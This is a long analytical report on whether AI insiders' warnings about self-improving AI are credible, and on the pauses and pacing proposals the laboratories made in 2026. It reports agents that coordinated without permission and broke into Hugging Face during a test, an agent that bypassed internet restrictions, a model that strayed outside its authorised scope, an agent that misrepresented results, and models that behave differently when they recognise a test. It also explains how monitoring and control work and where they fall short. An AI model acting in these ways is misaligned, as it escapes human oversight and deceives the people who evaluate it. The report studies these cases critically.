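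The technology writer Ramez Naam made a similar criticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September. He sees OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models had improved on other tests. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on tasks its researchers gave them rose from January to July, so the answer may depend on which tasks one counts.

Neither the system card nor the index rules out a smaller effect. A company would also report no doubling if its pace had risen by 50%. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI research is fully automated. AI is already helping researchers work faster, but the sharp acceleration described in the warnings remains untested, because nobody has observed what happens when AI does most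 of the research and the estimates of r are too uncertain to predict it.

### Is control failing to keep up?

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of developers losing control of their agents. It took place during an OpenAI hacking test from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

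Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report. It had taken OpenAI a week to discover what hundreds of its agents had done, and Hugging Face had noticed first. This delay is stronger evidence about the quality of OpenAI's monitoring than the break-in itself, because a developer that tests its agents' ability to hack should expect some of them to try to get out.

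METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. This conclusion is uncertain because investigators have to infer motives from what agents wrote and did. If METR is right, the agents were trying to do better on the test they had been given. Nothing in that account suggests a hidden plan to gain power or influence OpenAI's next model.

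The Hugging Face incident supports part of the feared sequence. It shows that a narrow goal can lead agents to break into an outside company's systems, that large numbers of them can coordinate without permission, and that a leading laboratory can fail to notice for days. But OpenAI had left safeguards off for the test, people stopped the agents once they knew, and about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join in. To hide its aims from its developers for months or years, a superintelligence would need abilities and lasting goals that these agents did not demonstrate. However, their failure to stay hidden does not show that a more capable system would also fail.

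Agents doing ordinary research behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues searched their agents' records for attempts to cheat and found nothing significant. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the results did not support them. In five cases, a secondary agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught the error each time. But the agents forgot explicit instructions as the days went by, including rules on exploration time and paper length. One saved an access credential in a shared code repository. These are small failures of control, though similar lapses could matter more if an agent worked on a laboratory's next model.

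Anthropic has published figures on how it supervises its own agents. About 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent can carry it out. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated checks, which pass about 50 to people.

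This is substantial supervision, but the figures do not show how well it works. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it. People also see only one in 2,000 of the flagged records. At ten minutes per record, reading them all would take more than 400 people working full time, so Anthropic has little choice but to let AI do most of the checking. That works only if the checking systems catch serious problems. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service.

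Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. The company must therefore either slow down its agents or check less of their work by hand. In one sample week in July, it devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the safety share was about 12%. Outsiders cannot judge whether that was enough without knowing what the computing power achieved.

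Evaluation is also becoming harder, because a test that models have mastered cannot show how much more capable a new model is than the last. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but could not set an upper bound because the model had reached the limit of METR's test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that models now take only months to master tests that designers expected to remain difficult for years.

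Developers admit the problem may get worse. OpenAI writes that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor", and its researcher Daniel Selsam has said that models are increasingly aware of their situation. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, better test results could be a bad sign. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, until people lose control. It also considers that capable models might discover better ways to align AI.

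The evidence partly supports the claim that control is failing to keep up. Laboratories have lost control of agents in tests, and their methods for evaluating and supervising models are under strain. There is no comparable evidence that a model has passed on harmful aims while building its successor, or that people could not stop a system once they discovered what it was doing.

### Data that only the laboratories hold

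Outsiders could settle some of these questions if laboratories released more data. To assess the acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues most want a breakdown of research spending, the rate at which algorithms are improving inside the companies, and the share of technical advances that comes from AI. Outside estimates of the computing power used to train leading models have been unreliable since 2024. There are almost no public data on how much is spent on agents that do research.

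The paper also proposes experiments that only a laboratory could run. The laboratory could randomly give some research teams more staff and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would show whether a million automated researchers would be useful without more chips, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the additional staff. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be subject to the same errors as other staff surveys, but would at least address whether adding researchers helps without adding computing power.

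Measuring control would require different records. Laboratories could publish every case in which an agent bypassed a restriction, how long they took to discover it, and whether safeguards were on. They could also plant harmful actions among their agents' ordinary work and report how many the monitors missed. For Anthropic's monitor, that count would be a far better measure of effectiveness than the number of actions it blocked.

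## Should the warnings be believed, given who makes them?

Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence that laboratories hold, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who have seen it. Critics object that these people have money and careers at stake and share an ideology. That is a good reason to give little weight to a warning that requires no sacrifice from the speaker or repeats what a colleague has just said. But it does not show that the danger isn't real, and employees who gave up money are harder to suspect of a financial motive.

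### Fear as advertising

A company that claims its product could destroy the world is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian article about From Inside, calls this effective advertising. Some critics suspect a coordinated campaign. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes Elon Musk calling the reaction to Coxon's resignation a "psy op" long in preparation. Musk owns a rival of Anthropic, and he soon endorsed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, so it is unclear how firmly he held this view.

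Advertising could explain why a chief executive talks about extinction, but it explains less well why employees do. Participants in From Inside said that their fears were sincere, though people who were only advertising would say the same. Timing is better evidence, since Hubinger was already giving such warnings in 2022, when, as Newton points out, Claude did not exist and Anthropic was not yet a $965 billion company. Coxon forfeited his Anthropic shares, so he could not profit if his warning raised their price. But he kept his OpenAI shares at first, and excitement about the whole industry might have raised their value.

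Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advises viewers to distrust her because a laboratory pays her. That is sensible, but it leaves open which way she might be biased. Her salary could lead her to exaggerate how powerful Google's models are, or to play down a danger that might lead to regulation. Viewers who cannot tell which should rely mostly on claims that someone else can check.

Even if the employees are sincere, their employers may still have a commercial motive for publicizing the warnings. A company can believe in the danger and also notice that talking about it impresses customers.

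### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering partly tested the theory that the warnings are advertising, since a prospectus is meant to attract investors. Reuters reported on a draft in late September. About 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks, compared with 48 on the business itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the version Anthropic later filed publicly, risks took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%. That is a slightly smaller share than in the draft but twice the share in SpaceX's prospectus.

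Anthropic kept its starkest wording in its IPO filing, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned about self-improvement, saying models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and make safe.

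American law requires companies to disclose the main risks when they offer shares to the public. Investors who lose money can sue if a company left out something important, and a clear warning makes such a lawsuit harder to win. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

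This protection has limits. A federal safe harbour shields many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but it does not apply to initial public offerings, where companies must convince courts that their warnings were specific enough. A company can also mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents, and this may be one reason it did so. A warning to shareholders does not prevent the victims of an AI disaster from suing, and Anthropic conceded that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

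Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would translate extinction into ordinary business risks, such as regulation, liability and reputational damage. The prediction was only partly right. Anthropic named the danger to humanity outright, but Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* also quotes passages in which the stated concern is harm to "our business".

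The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, because careful lawyers would probably have included it anyway. A more specific admission in the draft is stronger evidence. Anthropic wrote that models' awareness of being evaluated creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This supports Coxon's claim that models recognise tests, and it is unflattering to a company that markets itself on safety.

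The prospectus contains advertising too. In a letter to investors, the founders described Anthropic as "deeply values-driven" and founded in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. A reader could conclude that the technology is dangerous and that Anthropic is therefore the company to back. But warning of danger is a risky way to sell shares. Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing.

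### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. In the version Ough describes, public fear prompts regulation, leading laboratories influence it, and complying becomes so expensive that newcomers cannot compete.

This could work because some costs do not depend on a company's size. Suppose every developer had to pay $20 million a year for an audit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the audit would cost it about 0.06% of its annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of it.

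Laboratories try to influence legislation. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, cites an Axios report that executives are preparing for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe and want to shape the rules politicians would then adopt. In *AI #191*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. He describes it as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act, but weaker.

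A company that wanted to burden its competitors would normally ask for stricter rules. Lobbying for weak rules is also a form of capture, but frightening the public is a strange way to get them, since frightened voters tend to want strong rules. The insiders' own proposals are not obviously designed to exclude newcomers either. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules to the companies whose systems are best at AI research, currently the leading laboratories. A start-up would face those rules only once it had caught up, though the prospect might deter its investors.

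Parker Thayer, the researcher Musk was replying to, suspected a campaign to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". He pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund groups that warn about AI, have also invested in Anthropic. But regulation that severe would destroy the value of that investment, so Thayer's theory and the theory of capture cannot both explain the same warning.

### Who gets the blame?

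Newton thinks critics can also reasonably accuse AI companies of shifting blame. When agents break into another company, for example, talk of "rogue AI" draws attention away from the people who left the safeguards off.

Geoffrey Irving, who works in the field, makes a related accusation in The Jerusalem Post, that companies exaggerate their need for coordination. If nothing but a global agreement can slow the race, no company is to blame for continuing it. Companies may really face a prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September suggests that they can do more alone than this argument implies.

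This objection gives more reason to distrust companies' excuses than their employees' fears. Irving himself puts the chance of extinction at about half. Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo and is sceptical of predictions of doom, argues that it makes little difference to policy whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the teams building it are just "reckless and sloppy". Either would justify government oversight. The distinction would matter a great deal to the case for a ban, though, because better management can fix sloppiness.

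### Present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors objected to the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical future systems and ignored harms AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. Politicians and reporters have limited time, so each hearing or article about extinction could displace one about these problems.

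Something similar happened in February 2026, when Zoë Hitzig's complaint about advertising in ChatGPT got lost in the general alarm about AI.

But the two concerns do not always compete. In the AI Impacts survey, disinformation and extinction were both common worries. Whistleblower protections could help employees who report privacy violations as well as those who report an uncontrollable model. A pause in training frontier models would not help someone whom an existing system had unfairly refused a loan, so the objection is strongest against campaigns that ask only for a pause.

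### Doubts about the technology

Some sceptics think the insiders, whatever their motives, are wrong about what AI can become. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, still said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the magazine Alliancy. That month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, Expansión reported.

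If LeCun is right, laboratories could automate much of programming without producing a system that can direct its own research. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents managed the engineering but misjudged what to study, gives this some support. But the sequence the warnings describe does not require AI to match people at everything. A system that was very good only at AI research might still accelerate progress, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have human-level intelligence.

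Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun has founded a company that is developing a different kind of AI, and its investors would benefit if language models reached a dead end. Neither LeCun's company nor Phuong's salary proves either of them wrong.

### A small circle

Marshall is suspicious for a different reason. He associates the arguments about catastrophic risk with what he calls the "REL world", a network of people with shared assumptions. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he describes looking for a reliable narrator from outside it.

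The network is close-knit. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now runs the Alignment Research Center (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, began as a team at his centre. Many organisations in the field also share donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn.

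People who read the same essays and take jobs with one another's friends can all make the same mistake, but these ties don't show that they have. It is not surprising that the first people to study a neglected danger know one another. A better test of their warnings is whether people who start from different assumptions reach similar conclusions.

Alex Turner, who recently left Google DeepMind, is a partial example. Shapira says in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner was once among the most highly rated users of LessWrong, a forum central to this community, but has since left it. Turner thinks alignment research is going better than expected, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. He has broken with some of the community's beliefs, though he first learned to think about the subject there.

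David Robinson, who led the team that documented the safety of OpenAI's models, is a better example. He came from Washington policy and, when he joined in 2023, was sceptical of both the industry's promises and predictions of doom. By the time he resigned in October 2026, he could no longer rule out a catastrophe, and he wanted governments to regulate advanced AI much as they regulate aviation or nuclear power. Marshall considers him more reliable than most, but suspects that anyone who spends three years at a company absorbs some of its assumptions.

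Robinson's change of mind could therefore reflect what he saw at OpenAI or the influence of the colleagues he spent time with. But if critics reject witnesses both for having long experience of a laboratory and for lacking it, no one's warning could count as evidence.

### If the danger is real, why keep working there?

Binoy Kampmark complains in Independent Australia's *AI giants sound alarm while racing towards superintelligence* that developers warn of catastrophe while continuing the race. Punto Informatico compares them to a pilot who announces that the plane has an even chance of arriving, then starts the engines.

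Hypocrisy would not make the danger any smaller, but what people do is evidence of what they believe. Someone who really believed there was a one in ten chance of extinction might be expected to stop helping to build AI. One explanation is in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which suggests that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. That would make researchers' decisions to stay easier to understand, but it would also make the 10% much less informative.

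Neel Nanda answers that he believes his work at Google DeepMind directly reduces the risk, and that the companies will not stop building these systems just because he leaves.

The second part is probably true, but almost anyone at a laboratory could say it, including people who do nothing for safety. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that she often heard a similar argument in the industry: "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." The argument is much less convincing when thousands of people use it, because together they could slow a company down. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Kokotajlo says laboratory leaders also see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make matters worse. The leaders may each believe their own company is more responsible than its rivals, but they cannot all be right.

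Nanda's case therefore depends on whether his work lowers or raises the chance of extinction. Lowering it by just 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, on average, and raising it by the same amount would kill as many. Nobody can measure an effect that small to find out whether it is positive or negative.

Safety work can also make AI more dangerous. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. This made models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use, which intensified the race. Nanda may have good reasons to think his research is different, but his sincerity alone does not show that it is.

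He could also do safety research elsewhere. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. At METR he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether researchers are on track to solve it. But outside researchers often need a company's permission to see its models and records. METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation.

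Employees sometimes stay because they hope to influence decisions. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI contract with the Pentagon. He lobbied senior colleagues, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and proposed his own framework, but it was not evaluated and Google signed the contract. His failure shows how little a respected researcher may achieve when an important deal is at stake, though one failure over a military contract does not show that Nanda has no influence on safety research.

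Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight, avoids the charge of inconsistency, but his reason for leaving does not oblige anyone else to resign. Pachocki and Clark called for oversight while working at OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving freed Ladish to demand rules that Anthropic might dislike. He still has a conflict of interest, because Palisade, which he now runs, would have much less reason to exist if the danger turned out to be small.

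### How much should a warning change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule describes how far evidence should shift a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which means odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a warning that would be twice as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. They should double the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

A warning that costs the speaker money can be stronger evidence, because people are less likely to give up money for something they do not believe. If the danger had a 10% probability before the warning, and the warning is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the probability rises to about 31%. These numbers are illustrative.

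| How much likelier the warning is if the danger is real | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Four times as likely | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Coxon forfeited his shares, which makes it less plausible that he was advertising Anthropic but does not show that he was right. If he arrived at Anthropic already convinced and would have resigned whatever he saw there, his warning would be equally likely whether or not he was right, and it should leave the probability at 10%. Robinson is less certain, but his warning might justify a larger adjustment because his view changed while he was at OpenAI.

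The replies from Hubinger, Marks and Benton should count for less than three independent warnings, because all three men worked at the same company and were responding to Coxon. Once he had posted, sympathetic colleagues might well have agreed with him in public even if the danger was not real. If the warnings were independent, and Coxon's was four times as likely when the danger was real and each reply twice as likely, the odds would rise to 32 to 9, or 78%. If each reply was only 1.2 times as likely, the probability after all four warnings would be about 43%. If the replies were equally likely whether or not the danger was real, the probability would stay at 31%, where it stood after Coxon's warning alone.

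The same applies to the more than 1,100 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They all signed the same text, many after seeing that their bosses or colleagues had signed it.

Employees who stay silent also provide evidence about the danger. If 4% of employees would warn the public when the danger is real and 2% would do so when it is not, each warning doubles the odds that it is real. If four out of 100 employees speak up, counting only their warnings would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 64%, even if all 100 decided independently. But each of the other 96 was slightly more likely to stay silent if there was no danger, and including them brings the probability down to about 20%. Contracts and fear of retaliation keep many worried employees quiet, however, so silence should count for less than this.

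Warnings that people reach independently are therefore especially valuable. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast. He said he wasn't sure. Clark cannot have been echoing Coxon, although he may well have read Pachocki's post from two days earlier.

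## Have the laboratories changed course?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now give many of the same warnings as their employees. All three companies have paused or delayed some work, but none has stopped building more capable models. The training pauses whose length is known have lasted weeks, and most followed incidents in which a company's own agents escaped its control.

### From an option to a plan

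In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow down work on the most advanced AI, or halt it for a time. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company loosely modelled this idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Anthropic did not answer questions about how this would work and made no commitments.

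Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he did not consider the call genuine. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier. He also gave a slowdown "zero chance", partly because he thought Elon Musk would never agree to one. Three months later, Musk endorsed slower development. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold what they developed.

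OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than Anthropic had in June. In his 6 September post, *An Alien Mind*, he called racing forward at all costs "absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", Axios reported. He judged that no laboratory could responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer", which left room to continue at a lower speed, but he did not say how much lower.

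Six days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the first detailed proposal for slowing down by the head of a laboratory. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

Two things had changed his mind. The Hugging Face attack alarmed him, and he feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This second claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which later that month found no sustained doubling of the company's pace.

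Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier laboratory gives embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
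3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the last step could include a speed limit on self-improvement. However, Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supported export restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft.

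Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Admitting embedded evaluators was the only step a company could take by itself, but this step alone does not slow anything down. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

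### How a waiting period would work

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. Amodei uses "full" to mean that a model builds its successor without people.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model that advanced the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of a critical news article, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety research.

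A fixed wait matters little while each new model takes months to build, but it matters much more if automation shortens the cycle. If each model helped to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, even if a laboratory could train a model in a day.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI reaches a dangerous level after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while the waits Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

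Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to the proposed law for a different reason. He complained that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could halt it.

### How a limit on perplexity would work

Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki had suggested a different kind of limit, in which developers would agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he thinks that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027 and that monitoring might not keep up.

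The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

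Developers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The loss is about 1.39 in this example and would be 0 for perfect prediction. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so these are presumably losses. If so, and if OpenAI measured them per token, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, then below 2.2. Small differences in the score therefore separate models with very different abilities.

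Suppose developers agreed on a limit of 0.75. Each would test its model on the same text during pretraining and stop before the loss reached that limit. A developer could resume only after meeting the agreed safety milestone, such as having monitors that catch a certain proportion of planted harmful actions. This would limit how capable models become, but not how quickly a developer may approach the limit. Pachocki chose perplexity because the same measure works regardless of how much of the research was done by AI.

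Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself identified:

- Laboratories use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

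The third weakness is the most serious for a limit. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed score and then make the model much more capable in other ways, so the "other measurements" Pachocki wants to use alongside perplexity would have to cover that later training. A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, for instance by testing them on unusually unpredictable text, so outsiders would have to run the test.

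Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to challenge the safety case for each one by the time it is first used. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, so Altman's endorsement does not yet oblige OpenAI to do anything.

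### Meta's answer

In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Two months later, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, sounded much more worried. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote on 22 November that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He was impressed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician had produced with Claude, and considered AI research much less demanding. But it is much harder to check whether a research idea is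 worth pursuing than to check a proof.

The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that Wang criticised the industry's "default path" without saying whether Meta was on it. In a follow-up post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he cited Meta's part in the White House accord and the delay to Muse. He also said Zuckerberg had called on every laboratory to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving users rather than to self-improvement.

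That might not slow research. If a company cut the research share of its computing power from 50% to 20% while tripling the total, it would have 20% more for research than before. Serving users is also how Meta makes money.

### What the companies did

The table lists the main pauses, delays and pledges of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August measures. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported OpenAI's decisions in late September.

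| Date | Measure | Stated reason | Duration and latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from the public | Too good at finding software vulnerabilities | Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5, by June |
| August | OpenAI pauses training that prepares its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
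| August | Anthropic halts external hacking tests and pauses riskier training environments | Alignment and security, after its models broke into outside organisations | Several weeks |
| By mid-September | Meta delays Muse | Safety and security | Months, according to Wang |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators | To let outsiders verify safety practices | METR was working inside Anthropic by 15 October |
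| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had bypassed internet restrictions | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved, with no release reported at the time |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay in pretraining its next model | Security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
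| 30 November | Anthropic suspends the general release of new frontier models | It needs to detect misuse better | In force, with no end date |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a wait before new models help to improve later ones | To prevent full self-improvement | 14 days for each model |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, since agents can do little research without tools. The Associated Press gave a different reason for the pause, connecting it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. It is unclear how long the pause lasted. By 24 November, Wright reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to train increasingly powerful systems.

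Only the measures that affect training or internal research could slow self-improvement, because a company can still use a model it withholds from release to build the next one. Anthropic's delay is the longest of these measures with a known length. Amodei said it could last beyond January if he was not satisfied with progress by then.

The companies continued to release models between the pauses. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after lifting the hold on its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac. It released Opus 5.5 three weeks later, ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress. Google has released models more quickly, with four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

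### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic has largely kept its promise about embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

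Other evaluators have a narrower role and less independence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend them.

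METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Not seeing the architecture could matter for self-improvement, because automated research might speed up progress partly by finding better architectures. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were doing good things by letting evaluators in but had not delivered the full access they had promised.

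A voluntary pledge also leaves a company free to oppose mandatory audits. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, who accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit proposals in states including Massachusetts.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

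The change permits a laboratory in a close race to continue with inadequate safeguards. This weakens the policy in the situation where pausing would have set the company back most, since a laboratory with a large lead can pause without losing much.

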